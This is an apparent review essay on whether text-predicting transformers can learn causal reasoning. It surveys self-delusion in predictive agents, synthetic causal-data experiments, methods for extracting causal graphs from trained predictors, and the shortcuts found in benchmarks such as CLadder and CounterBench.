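*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes how this could happen in a language model. A user asks about a research paper, and the model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote it. People who name an author in the training text usually know who it is, so the model continues as though the name had come from someone who knew, and builds further claims on its guess. A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model's predictions about the people in its training data are already correct.

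Ortega and colleagues propose fixing the problem by changing the training. The model makes its own choice and continues from there, while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done at that point. Training increases the probability the model gives to the expert's choice and never treats the model's own choice as a correct example. The researchers call this counterfactual teaching. The model learns to predict everything it didn't choose, such as the contents of the box, in the usual way.

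A chatbot would need counterfactual teaching on its own words and ordinary training on the user's words. Either party could produce any given word, so the model would have to learn how to treat each word in both roles. The method also requires an expert who can respond to the model's choices during training. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem. More recordings wouldn't solve it, because the expert's hidden knowledge confounds all of them.

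Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on the results of its own actions eliminates these delusions without an expert, at least in a simplified setting with a clear reward. They also show that retraining corrects a related mistake, in which a model predicts that its future choices will be as bad as those in its training data.

Their example is a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, any other sequence that starts with diamonds loses, and starting with hearts wins half of the time. If the training data come from random players, only a quarter of those who start with diamonds win. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with diamonds only a third of the time, even though it would win every game it started that way. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games raises that share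 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

Many chatbots go through a similar process, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. Douglas and colleagues suggest this may be one reason such training makes models more capable. Their experiments used small games, so the benefit for language models is an extrapolation.

Self-delusion also matters less when the prompt contains the information that the writers of the training text had. For example, if the user pastes in the research paper's title page, the model doesn't have to guess the author.

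### A comparison of architectures

The arguments so far would apply to almost any network that predicts text, but Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, criticise the decoder-only transformer specifically. In an encoder, such as the older language model BERT, each position can draw on the whole text, including what comes later. Roy and colleagues expected this to help the model combine scattered premises. A decoder that reads a rule before the fact that the rule needs can't go back and update its representation of the rule. It can only combine the two at a later position, or write out an intermediate conclusion and continue from that.

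They tested this on logic puzzles. For example, if Batman is kind and generous, anyone kind and generous is helpful, and anyone helpful is friendly, is Batman friendly? Answering takes two steps. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) several models on 40,000 puzzles with zero to seven steps, then gave them two tests of 3,600 puzzles with up to eleven steps. One test used ordinary words, and the other replaced them with random strings such as "a#d}". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

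| Model | Architecture | Fine-tuned? | Ordinary words | Scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Encoder | Yes | 71 | 61 |
| BART-Base | Encoder and decoder | Yes | 74 | 55 |
| Flan-T5 Base | Encoder and decoder | Yes | 76 | 54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Decoder-only | Yes | 73 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | Decoder-only (assumed) | No | 64 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Decoder-only (assumed) | No | 93 | 65 |
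| GPT-5 | Decoder-only (assumed) | No | 100 | 100 |

The fine-tuned models give only weak evidence that encoders have an advantage. On ordinary words, the decoder-only Qwen3 did slightly better than BERT. On scrambled words, BERT was ahead by at least six points, but the two models that combine an encoder with a decoder did barely better than Qwen3. On a second measure, how well a model's scores separate true conclusions from false ones, Qwen3 was at chance on ordinary words but level with BERT on scrambled ones.

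When the words were scrambled, Qwen3's accuracy fell to chance by three steps and BERT's by seven. Both models had trained on problems of these lengths, so the unfamiliar vocabulary must have caused much of the difficulty. The fine-tuned models are also small by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. They differ in size and original training data as well as architecture, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the encoder.

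GPT-5's perfect scores show that a decoder-only design, if GPT-5 has one, doesn't prevent this kind of reasoning. Roy and colleagues suggest that the model's size and step-by-step reasoning explain the result. They estimate that GPT-5 took about 90 hours per test and BERT about 10 minutes, though on different hardware. Their argument for encoders is therefore mainly about efficiency.

The puzzles also test logical deduction, which Roy and colleagues consider a building block of causal reasoning, but no puzzle asks what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. For example, a puzzle could include the rule "If the ground is wet, it has rained." A model that deduced rain from wet ground would get full marks, even if it would also predict that wetting the ground with a hose causes rain.

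### Data, objective and architecture

Pearl's argument and the rain example are about training data. No model, whatever its architecture or objective, can learn from records of rain and wet ground alone what hosing the ground would do. But one accurate statement that rain wets the ground, and not the reverse, would be enough to work out the answer.

The text-prediction objective also rewards a model for reproducing common mistakes, and the model learns to predict people's choices without observing the consequences of its own. Developers can change the objective after the initial training, for example by training the model on ratings of its answers, but the model may also learn mistakes that the raters share.

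Only the argument about encoders concerns architecture. The decoder-only design may make some deductions slower or require more computation, but switching to an encoder would not let a model determine whether rain causes wet ground or the reverse.

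## Transformers trained on artificial causal data

Outsiders rarely know what text a released language model was trained on, so they can't easily tell whether it merely repeats causal facts. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing a small causal model, generating text or measurements from it, and training a transformer only on that data. They can then check every answer against the causal model, and the transformer can't have memorised anything from the web. These experiments can test whether learning to predict sequences can produce causal knowledge, but they don't establish that it has done so in GPT or Claude, whose training text is far messier.

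### Counterfactuals in an invented language

Butkus and Kriegeskorte, who dispute Pearl's claim that training on prediction confines a network to the level of seeing, ran the most direct test. Butkus and Kriegeskorte generated text from structural causal models with four variables, each computed by the rule

V_j ← U_j + w_jj + Σ_i w_ij V_i

U_j is noise drawn from a normal distribution, w_jj is a constant, and the sum runs over the variables that come before V_j in a fixed order. Every weight w is −1, 0 or 1, and a weight of 0 between two variables means no arrow connects them. Ten weights with three possible values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models. Each model has a four-letter name, such as ARTQ.

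The text contains two kinds of strings. A data string lists a model's name, the values chosen for up to two of its variables, and the values that resulted in one noisy run. An inference string contains a worked counterfactual: one or two observed values, up to two changes, and the correct mean and standard deviation for each variable after the changes.

As an invented example, suppose a model includes the rules V₁ ← U₁ + 1 and V₂ ← U₂ + V₁, and in one case V₁ was 1.2 and V₂ was 0.9. The noise U₂ must have been 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. If someone had set V₁ to −2, V₂ would have been −2 − 0.3 = −2.3. To complete such a string correctly, the network needs the named model's weights and a procedure for inferring the noise and reusing it.

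The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token of these strings. For 1,000 randomly chosen models, the training text included data strings but no worked counterfactuals. The network still answered counterfactual questions about these models almost perfectly. Its predicted means were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. The strings express numbers in steps of 0.1, so most answers must have been as close as the notation allows. The error was about the same, at 0.017, on models whose worked counterfactuals were in the training text.

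The training text didn't contain the answers for the 1,000 models, so the network can't have memorised them. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude in their NeurIPS paper that the network combined the causal structures it had discovered with a general method for counterfactuals that it had learned from other models. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a text predictor can only repeat causal facts.

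The test was easy in some ways. The network had practised on 58,049 of the 59,049 possible models, so the remaining ones were new combinations of familiar parts. It also received about 3,000 data strings for each of these remaining models, all accurate and in the same format. On the web, by contrast, one treatment may have a dozen names, reports of experiments are mixed with reports of correlations, and hardly any counterfactual comes with an exact answer. In a thread about the study, Butkus (2025) lists as an open question whether the findings extend to real language models and more complex causal structures.

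### Why the result does not contradict the hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem concerns what data from a lower level can determine about a higher one. The text in this experiment came from all three levels. The data strings included interventions, and the inference strings included counterfactuals for other models.

Both kinds of string were necessary. Suppose that in the invented example the noise U₂ reverses its sign whenever V₁ is negative. The noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, so this changes none of the probabilities, even under interventions. But it changes the counterfactual value of V₂ from −2.3 to −2 + 0.3 = −1.7. No number of data strings could distinguish the two versions. However, the noise kept its sign in every worked counterfactual, so the network could learn this convention and apply it to the 1,000 models without worked examples. The convention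 was correct there because the researchers had built all the models in the same way.

The restrictions on the models also make the weights easier to infer. A statistician who knew the order of the variables, and that the relations were linear with independent noise, could recover the weights from observational data by ordinary regression. The network wasn't given this information, but all its training text came from models that met these restrictions.

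Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, describe the same effect in a transformer trained on artificial examples to work out which of two variables causes the other. The choice of training examples implicitly favours some causal models over others, even though the network seems to do without the assumptions that traditional methods state openly. If real data come from a different kind of system, the network may have learned the wrong assumptions.

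A network can also receive the relevant cases in its prompt instead of learning them during training. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) studies this with a linear regression task where the network has to infer the noise from the prompt and copy it into the changed case. The calculation is like the one with V₁ and V₂, but the network's weights stay fixed while it learns about the new system.

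### Reading and overwriting the network's causal model

Accurate answers don't show how the network computes them. Butkus and Kriegeskorte therefore trained linear readouts to recover each of the ten weights from the network's activations just after it had processed a model's four-letter name. They tested the readouts on 1,000 models that weren't in the readouts' training data.

Guessing would be right a third of the time. The readout for the constant of V₁ was right nearly every time in the middle layers. For most of the other weights, accuracy in the best layer was between 65 and 77 per cent. The readout for the constant of V₄ never did better than about 50 per cent. Since the network's answers were almost perfect, it must have had access to this information. It may have stored some weights in a way that a linear readout can't recover, or computed them only when a question required them.

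The researchers then took a question about model ARTQ, in which V₁ has no effect on V₂, and adjusted the activations in the network's third layer until the readout gave a weight of 1 instead of 0 for that effect. The network's answers changed to those that are correct for a model with an arrow from V₁ to V₂.

This is better evidence than the readout alone, for the same reasons that activation patching is more informative than correlations. The adjustment targeted the readout, not the final answers, so it would be a strange coincidence if the answers were right for another reason. But the readout for this weight was right only 40 per cent of the time in that layer, and a single question can't show how reliably the method works. (Butkus says the full paper contains more quantitative results.) The number of successful edits matters because mappings between activations and causal variables have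 misled researchers before, as with the directions that seemed to carry a one in addition.

### Inferring a cause that is not in the text

Every variable in the invented language has a name, but in ordinary text the cause of what people write is often unstated, and a reader has to infer it from its effects. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) studied this kind of inference in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes via a Context-Invariant Mechanism*, using networks with 4,051 parameters, small enough to examine in detail.

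The text consists of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stands for the value of a cause, plus or minus, and the other two stand for its effects. Each effect matches the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context, and each context has its own alphabet. If the probability is 0.8, knowing only that one effect is plus makes the cause four times as likely to be plus as minus. Two pluses raise the odds to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent, while a plus and a minus cancel out.

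In one context, the networks had no training in predicting the cause after both effects, so they could only get this right by transferring the rule from the other two alphabets. Across 45 networks, the predictions were less accurate in these cases than elsewhere, but far better than chance. The networks also had an internal value that tracked the evidence about the cause, and altering it changed the predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

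Such a network has learned to infer an unseen cause from its effects, but it hasn't learned which variable is the cause. As with the records of rain and wet ground, the same probabilities fit more than one causal graph. For example, the first effect could influence the supposed cause, which then influences the second effect. Mohammadpour and Franke stress the general limits on recovering causes from such data.

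### Whether training favours causes

A network can often predict something from its causes or from its consequences. For example, it could predict whether a road has flooded from the rainfall and the height of the river, or from the closure signs that appear afterwards. The signs may predict flooding very well, but a network that relies on them will fail in a town that never puts any up.

Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026), in *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, identify conditions under which ordinary training leads a transformer to base its predictions on the causes. The effect, which they call correlation crowding-out, occurs when the causes correlate strongly with each other, as rainfall and river height do. In the first stage, occupation, the weights for the direction that the causes share grow fastest. In the second, crowding-out, the network's attention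 shifts from the causes' descendants to the causes, until the network relies almost exclusively on the causes.

The proof covers a simplified transformer and data from a minimal causal chain, and it requires the shared direction to be dominant in a precise sense. The researchers also show the effect in simulated and real examples from vision and language. They claim only that ordinary training can produce this result under suitable conditions, which don't always hold. For example, every network in De Felice and colleagues' test with green odd digits learned to rely on colour.

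*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) shows how another property of the training data affects the way a small transformer learns to continue a sequence. The transformer can look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, or it can learn that the answer usually stands at a certain position, a shortcut that fails on new kinds of sequences. With the same architecture and objective, it provably learns the general method if the distances between the relevant tokens vary enough during training, and otherwise it learns the shortcut.

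### Reading a causal graph from a trained predictor

If a predictor learns causal structure as a by-product, researchers may be able to extract a causal graph from it, and so use forecasting networks to discover causes. Three recent methods attempt this, one using attention, one using gradients and one using predicted probabilities.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, used transformers that other researchers had trained on records of Othello and chess games. The networks learned to predict the next move without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Rohekar and colleagues extracted graphs from the networks to show which earlier moves led to each later one. In one Othello game, Black's first move turns over a disc that makes Black's second move possible, while White's move in between has nothing to do with it. The graph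 for that game has an arrow from Black's first move to Black's second and none between Black's first move and White's.

The method starts from the attention weights in the last layer, which measure how much each position draws on earlier ones. It treats them as total influences along all routes in a linear causal model. If G contains the strengths of the direct arrows, the total influences are

(I − G)⁻¹ = I + G + G² + …

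where G² adds up the routes with two arrows, and so on. In an invented example, move 1 affects move 2 with strength 0.5, and move 2 affects move 3 with strength 0.4. Move 1 then has a total influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on move 3, even without a direct arrow. Looking at the attention weight alone, one might draw an arrow there. The method therefore tests whether the two moves are still related once move 2 is held fixed, and removes the arrow if they aren't. Each sequence and each attention head gets its own graph.

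Nobody has a list of correct graphs for thousands of games, so Rohekar and colleagues tested the method indirectly. They gave the networks random sequences of legal moves, unlike the purposeful games in the training data, and calculated how clearly the attention weights separated related from unrelated moves. The networks chose a legal next move more often when the separation was clearer. For Othello sequences of 15 to 22 moves, the difference in separation between legal and illegal choices was statistically significant. With raw attention weights, it was significant at only one tested length. Switching off the heads with the least distinct graphs also harmed performance less than switching off those with the most distinct graphs.

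The heads with distinct graphs evidently matter for choosing legal moves. This does not show that the graphs are correct, since a network might simply have sharper attention in positions that it handles well. Mohammadpour and Franke also criticise some earlier work on attention for using designs in which the causal structure inside the network automatically matches the one that generated the data. The rules of Othello provide an independent standard for the graphs, but a systematic comparison would require working out which moves made which others possible.

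Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, use gradients, which measure how much a prediction changes when an input changes slightly. Their data are several quantities measured over time. They prove that, under their assumptions, variable j directly affects variable i after a delay of ℓ steps if and only if

E[(∂ log p(x_i,t | past) / ∂x_j,t−ℓ)²] > 0

To check the condition, one slightly changes an earlier value of j, measures how much the probability of the current value of i changes, squares that change so that increases and decreases can't cancel, and averages over the data. The condition depends on the whole distribution of i, so it can detect an influence that makes i more variable without changing its average.

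In practice, Wang and colleagues estimate these sensitivities with a related technique and keep the strongest few for each variable. On simulated data, the method matched or outperformed established ones overall, and its advantage was clearest when relations were complicated, delays were long and data were plentiful. In deep transformers, attention weights revealed little about the causal structure, though they revealed much more in transformers with one layer. Each layer mixes information from different positions, so an attention weight in a late layer no longer refers to one original input.

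In *TRACE*, Math and Lienhart (2026) compare predicted probabilities to find direct causes in sequences of separate events. To test whether a battery fault directly causes a later camera error in a car's log, they use a trained network to predict the probability of the camera error with and without information about the battery fault. They replace the events in between with random ones to block indirect influences, and average over many replacements. If the difference is large enough, they draw an arrow from the fault to the error.

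Math and Lienhart tested this on simulated sequences with 1,000 types of events. They used the F1 score, which is 1 only if a method finds all the true arrows and no false ones. TRACE scored 0.91, compared with 0.50 for attention weights and 0.69 for a simpler comparison of probabilities. It worked even before the network had finished learning to predict the sequences. A later version of the paper, *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, proves that reducing the prediction loss also reduces an upper bound on the error in identifying causes. The researchers also applied the method to real car logs with about 29,100 types of events, but the true graph for these is unknown. They recommend treating the graphs as hypotheses for experts to check.

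### What the extracted graphs assume

In each of these papers, inferring causes from predictions depends on assumptions about the data, and training the network doesn't check them. The papers' titles nevertheless suggest that a good predictor contains the causal graph.

| Method | What it reads | Hidden common causes | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohekar and colleagues | Attention in the last layer | Allowed | Linear relations and bell-curve noise |
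| Wang and colleagues | Sensitivity to earlier inputs | Allowed only if they create no false links | No effects within a single time step; delays no longer than the network's input |
| Math and Lienhart (TRACE) | Changes in predicted probabilities | Not allowed | A network that predicts almost as well as possible |

The assumption about hidden common causes is the most important. Suppose a weather station records a barometer's needle and the rain, but not the air pressure, which affects both. The needle falls before it rains, so a good forecaster will use it. The forecast is then sensitive to the needle, and the method draws an arrow from the needle to the rain. Better predictions would not remove the arrow, because the needle does help predict rain.

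Wang and colleagues observed this problem in their own simulations, where accuracy fell as they hid more variables. To reduce it, they pass the transformer's graph to an older algorithm that allows for hidden causes. This improved the results considerably, but it is then the older algorithm that separates causes from mere correlations. Rohekar and colleagues use an algorithm of this type from the start. Such algorithms produce a less definite graph, which can leave open whether one event causes another or the two share a hidden cause.

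All three methods also assume some form of faithfulness, which means that a variable is statistically dependent on everything that directly influences it. This assumption fails if, for example, a drug lowers blood pressure directly but raises it by the same amount through a side effect, so that the drug and blood pressure appear unrelated. Exact cancellation is rare, but with limited data an influence that nearly cancels is just as hard to find. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues tested neural methods for discovering causal graphs and identified faithfulness as a critical bottleneck because the assumption is likely to fail.

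The methods take the direction of each arrow from the order of events. This is reasonable for car logs and board games, where causes come before their effects. *Models with a Cause* applies the same idea to text and proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model of how tokens depend on earlier ones, if the text satisfies the standard assumptions. But this model would describe how the text is produced rather than the events the text is about. Sentences often mention an effect before its cause, so even a perfect graph of token dependencies would not show that rain wets the ground.

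### A simpler predictor does as well

Even when the assumptions hold, an accurate graph need not reflect any special ability of the network. Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, began with a promising result of their own. They had trained Mamba, a type of sequence network that competes with the transformer, to predict the next step of several measurements. When they multiplied its output weights by its input weights, the result seemed to show which variables influenced which:

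S = |W_out W_in|

They then tried to refute this finding, and largely succeeded.

They began by replacing Mamba with a plain linear network that has nothing between its input and output weights. Each entry of S is then the amount by which one variable's current value changes the forecast for another, as in ordinary regression. The linear network recovered the causal graphs at least as well as Mamba on all six simulated datasets, which suggests that the apparent discovery of causes was mostly regression. On one dataset, a chaotic system with three variables, the linear network scored 0.94 and Mamba 0.52, where the score is the probability that a true arrow ranks above a false one and 0.5 is chance.

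Better-known methods scored higher still. On one set of simulations with 20 variables, lasso, a form of regression that sets weak influences to zero, scored 0.98, while the bottleneck scored 0.73. On Lorenz-96, a standard simulation loosely based on the atmosphere, a method based on tests of independence scored 0.986. Granger's 1969 test, which checks whether one variable's past helps to predict another, scored 0.979. Mamba scored 0.722, the lowest of the main methods.

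On climate records, the ranking depended on which arrows the researchers counted as true. They originally included arrows between two El Niño indices that measure the same physical signal with opposite signs, and Granger's test came first. Without those arrows, it came last and Mamba came first. Only three true arrows remained, so both rankings are weak evidence about the methods.

The amount of data confounded a test of whether interventional data helped the bottleneck more than lasso. Adding interventional data improved the bottleneck's graphs much more than lasso's in all 12 configurations, with very small p-values, but it also enlarged the dataset. When Lade and colleagues equalised the amounts of data, roughly 60 per cent of the advantage disappeared. Repeating the experiment with more random starting points had only made the misleading result look more certain.

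The rest of the advantage came from an unusual intervention that replaced a variable with fresh random noise at every step. When the researchers instead held the variable constant, as in do(X = c), the average advantage fell to 0.002. Granger's test also benefited from the random noise, and with 30 variables it gained more than the bottleneck did. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck handled corrupted data well but did not extract causal information.

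These results don't refute Wang and colleagues or Math and Lienhart, who read the network in other ways. The findings partly agree, since Wang and colleagues also report that traditional methods work efficiently when relations are linear, and the bottleneck clearly beat regression in only one setting, where the data were mildly nonlinear. Wang and colleagues also note that their theorem holds for any model that fits the distribution, not only a transformer. A transformer may be the best available predictor for a complicated system, but turning its predictions into a causal graph requires assumptions about hidden causes, timing and faithfulness, and a linear regression can use the same assumptions.

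## Tests of causal reasoning in released language models

Small transformers can learn counterfactual reasoning from artificial text, but this doesn't show whether GPT or Claude learned it from the web. To find out, researchers mostly give released models large sets of causal questions. Scores have risen steeply since 2023. However, one of the most widely used tests contains shortcuts, surface patterns that predict the right answer without causal reasoning, so a high score on it is weak evidence of such reasoning. The best evidence that some models can reason about causes comes from a newer test, in which they analyse data and have to recognise when a question has no answer.

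### How CLadder makes a question

Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023 to test what Jin calls pure causal reasoning. A program generates the questions. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) lists the four parts of each question: a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a query, a procedure that computes the correct answer, and a template that puts the question into English. The queries cover seeing, doing and imagining.

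A question describes an imaginary world and its causal graph, states some facts or probabilities, and then asks something with a yes-or-no answer. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reprints one in which having a brother and a candle with wax together make a room dark. Given that the candle has wax, would the room be dark without the brother? The answer is no, because darkness requires both. The story is absurd so that knowing about candles doesn't help. A matching question has the same structure but a sensible story, in which someone blows out the candle.

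Other questions involve probabilities. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reprints one in which an alarm rings for 42 per cent of people who don't drink coffee and 66 per cent of people who do. The question is whether drinking coffee will increase the chance of the alarm ringing, and the expected answer is yes. This follows if coffee and the alarm have no common cause, which a reader has to check in the graph.

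Guessing gets about half of such questions right. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 62 per cent and the first LLaMA model 44 per cent. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with the original program and gave them to newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent when it answered immediately and 95 per cent with reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 92 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent.

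### Answers without causal reasoning

A model can't memorise the answers to new questions in advance, but it can still learn how the program writes questions. Clarke and colleagues found that many CLadder questions about the effect of an action can be answered by comparing only the first two probabilities. A model can say that the action increases the outcome if the second probability is larger, and reverse the answer if the question asks about a decrease. This shortcut is almost always right, even for questions that list as many as seven probabilities.

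The shortcut fails on a version of the vitamin pill example. Suppose a question says that 10 per cent of non-exercisers are healthy without the pill and 20 per cent with it, that 70 per cent of exercisers are healthy without it and 40 per cent with it, and that half the population exercises. Going by the first two numbers, the pill seems to help. But the chance of good health would be (0.20 + 0.40)/2 = 0.30 if everyone took the pill and (0.10 + 0.70)/2 = 0.40 if nobody did, so the correct answer is that the pill does harm. The shortcut works as well as it does on CLadder only because questions like this are rare there.

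They do exist, though. One question that Yu and Zhou reprint asks whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. It says that 71 per cent of patients who were not assigned a drug have low cholesterol, compared with 76 per cent of those who were. In this odd world, 48 per cent of the first group have a sister but only 8 per cent of the second. Comparing the first two numbers gives "yes". The question also involves an unobserved variable, and its four numbers are what we need to treat the drug assignment as an instrument. An instrument is something that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it. The standard calculation divides the change in the outcome by the change in the cause:

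(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125

The negative sign means that having a sister lowers the chance of low cholesterol, so the correct answer is "no".

To test how well shortcuts could work, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It received no causal graph, but its inputs included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether phrases such as "less likely" appeared. After training on other CLadder questions, it answered 87 per cent correctly, more than any of the GPT models did without reasoning.

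Some CLadder questions can be answered without even using the numbers. Collider bias is the correlation that appears between two unrelated causes when we look only at cases where their shared effect occurred. For example, two diseases that both put people in hospital may be correlated among hospital patients even if neither affects the other. CLadder's questions about collider bias state a correlation, but the program that computes the answers never uses it. The answer is always "no" if the question asks whether one thing affects the other, and "yes" if it asks whether one thing does *not* affect the other. The random forest got all of these questions right.

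Language models can learn such patterns too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models on published CLadder questions. The models had scored between 52 and 64 per cent before fine-tuning. After 2,000 examples, all four scored above 80 per cent on the new questions, and after 16,000 they scored above 94 per cent. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as quickly as the largest, with 32 billion. The researchers think the commercial models probably also saw CLadder during training, because many public repositories contain copies. They cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in the style of CLadder without being asked.

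### Questions with missing information

Clarke and colleagues also removed the graph, the background conditions, or both from the questions. In theory, both are necessary to determine what an action would do, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

They take this as a sign that the models weren't doing formal causal reasoning. But a good human student might not lose much accuracy either, because CLadder supplies exactly the probabilities that the correct calculation needs. If a question gives separate recovery rates for exercisers and non-exercisers, and the share of people who exercise, a student who knows the usual formulas can guess that exercise is a confounder. Because the questions are yes-or-no, a model also can't say that information is missing.

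In a harsher test, Clarke and colleagues deleted the first probability, the second or all of them from the questions, and the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Some questions can be answered by valid reasoning without any probabilities. The question about the candle contains none. About 10 per cent of the new questions are of that type, and a model that answered all of them correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 5 points above chance. In other questions, the graph alone shows that the action has no effect. Such cases are unlikely to account for the whole 11 to 21 points, so the models were probably also using patterns in the wording or their knowledge of the subject.

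Small changes to a question sometimes had large effects on accuracy. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", it was wrong nearly every time. On an almost identical question with different variables, it was right only 8 per cent of the time, and deleting any one of several unimportant words raised its accuracy to nearly 100 per cent. A reliable reasoner would not be this sensitive to small changes, whether or not it had seen CLadder before.

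### Familiar words

A model can also answer correctly because it already knows the subject. Chi and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2024 with CausalProbe, a test based on news articles published after the models' training data ended. According to Yu and Zhou, Chi and colleagues concluded that models were limited to "level-1" causal reasoning, which roughly means recalling causal knowledge. Corr2Cause, a test from 2023, avoids familiar subjects by using abstract variables. The model is given a list of correlations between them and must decide whether a causal conclusion follows. Models at the time did little better than chance. Neither result is much evidence about current reasoning models.

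Yu and Zhou's method, Caliper, replaces the variable names in CLadder questions, so that "smoking" becomes X1 and "cancer" becomes X2. The graph, the numbers and the correct answer stay the same. A model that used only the graph and the numbers would be equally accurate on both versions.

When the names were removed from questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8 to 54.2 per cent, and that of nine larger ones fell from 64.2 to 57.5. The small models' accuracy fell most on stories about topics on which they presumably had strong biases, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points). On the question about sisters and cholesterol, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered "no" with 99 per cent confidence, but switched to "yes" with 55 per cent confidence once the names were gone. It had probably relied on the fact that sisters don't affect cholesterol,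 which happened to lead to the correct answer.

The small models lost only 2.7 points on counterfactual questions and nothing on questions about seeing. Yu and Zhou argue that the second result shows renaming doesn't simply make every question harder. But accuracy on those questions was already near chance, at 50.8 per cent, so renaming could hardly lower it. Renaming also made no difference to questions that already used nonsense words, but this check has the same problem, because the models that could still give varied answers scored near chance on those questions.

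Renaming also made some questions harder to understand. The coffee question still has "drink coffee" at the beginning but ends with "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?", so a reader has to work out that X2 means drinking. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some phrases become ungrammatical but doubt that this explains most of the effect.

They found larger drops on two multiple-choice tests, CRASS and e-CARE, where the nine larger models lost about 30 and 18 points. They replaced every noun in these tests. The questions rely on everyday knowledge about causes, so replacing the nouns can remove the information needed to answer them. These drops are therefore weaker evidence than the ones on CLadder.

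The study's main limitation is that it made the models answer immediately, without any reasoning. It also left out closed models such as GPT and Claude. Yu and Zhou separately tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that stronger reasoning models don't need familiar words. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1 per cent on CLadder's published questions with nonsense words and 95.2 per cent on those with stories that contradict common sense. It scored 94.7 per cent on the new questions, which have ordinary stories. The model may have seen the published questions during training, but Caliper's findings may not apply to it.

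### A test with invented names

If models have learned causal reasoning and not just CLadder's patterns, they should also do well on similar tests. CounterBench, by Chen and colleagues, has 1,200 counterfactual questions about events with invented names, linked by fixed rules instead of probabilities. Half the answers are "yes". In a typical question, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog causes Skrim. Zimb happens if Skrim or Druk does, and Zimb causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. The model must say whether Wrox would happen without Nuv.

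Without Nuv, there is no Druk. The absence of Druk causes Plog, and then Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox follow in turn, so the answer is yes. Chen and colleagues show two wrong answers to a version of this question. One includes a correct graph but fails to account for the "not", and its conclusion is that nothing happens.

Clarke and colleagues found that every commercial model they tested on CounterBench scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, no better than guessing. These were all OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result doesn't cover Claude or Gemini. The prompt asked for a one-word answer. Four small open-weight models also scored at chance.

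The prompt greatly affects the scores of models that don't reason before answering. In Chen and colleagues' own study, GPT-4o scored 52.8 per cent when it had to begin with "yes" or "no", and 75.8 per cent when it was instructed to write out the graph and the calculation. It scored 89.4 per cent with a prompt that included worked examples and instructions to apply the rules step by step and then check the result. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 51.9 to 91.8 per cent.

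This doesn't fully explain why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3 and 52.1 per cent even with reasoning switched on. Both got over 93 per cent on CLadder's questions of this type, such as the one about the candle, although those are shorter. A model that gives the same answer to every CounterBench question scores exactly 50 per cent, and several models in the earlier study gave the same answer almost every time. The test's conventions may also take practice to learn. Two doctoral students scored about 98 per cent, but they had practice examples, written guidelines and a discussion beforehand.

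The random forest scored 79 per cent on CounterBench, which suggests that this test has shortcuts too, but only 49 per cent on the corresponding questions in CLadder. Until someone examines the answers in detail, the language models' chance-level scores are a reason to doubt that success on CLadder carries over to other tests, but they are weak evidence that the newest models can't follow a chain of causes.

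### Whether the test or the models fail

CLadder clearly can't show that a model reasons about causes. If a random forest that ignores the causal graph gets 87 per cent, a language model's 90 per cent could come from similar patterns. This doesn't mean that the models can't reason about causes.

Clarke and colleagues go further and call learned patterns the most likely explanation for the high scores. If so, we would expect models to do best where the patterns are most reliable. Their results for different types of question don't fit this well:

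| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an action | 97% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Effect on those who received the treatment | 99% | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 59% | 95% | 70% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 49% | 89% | 94% | 93% |

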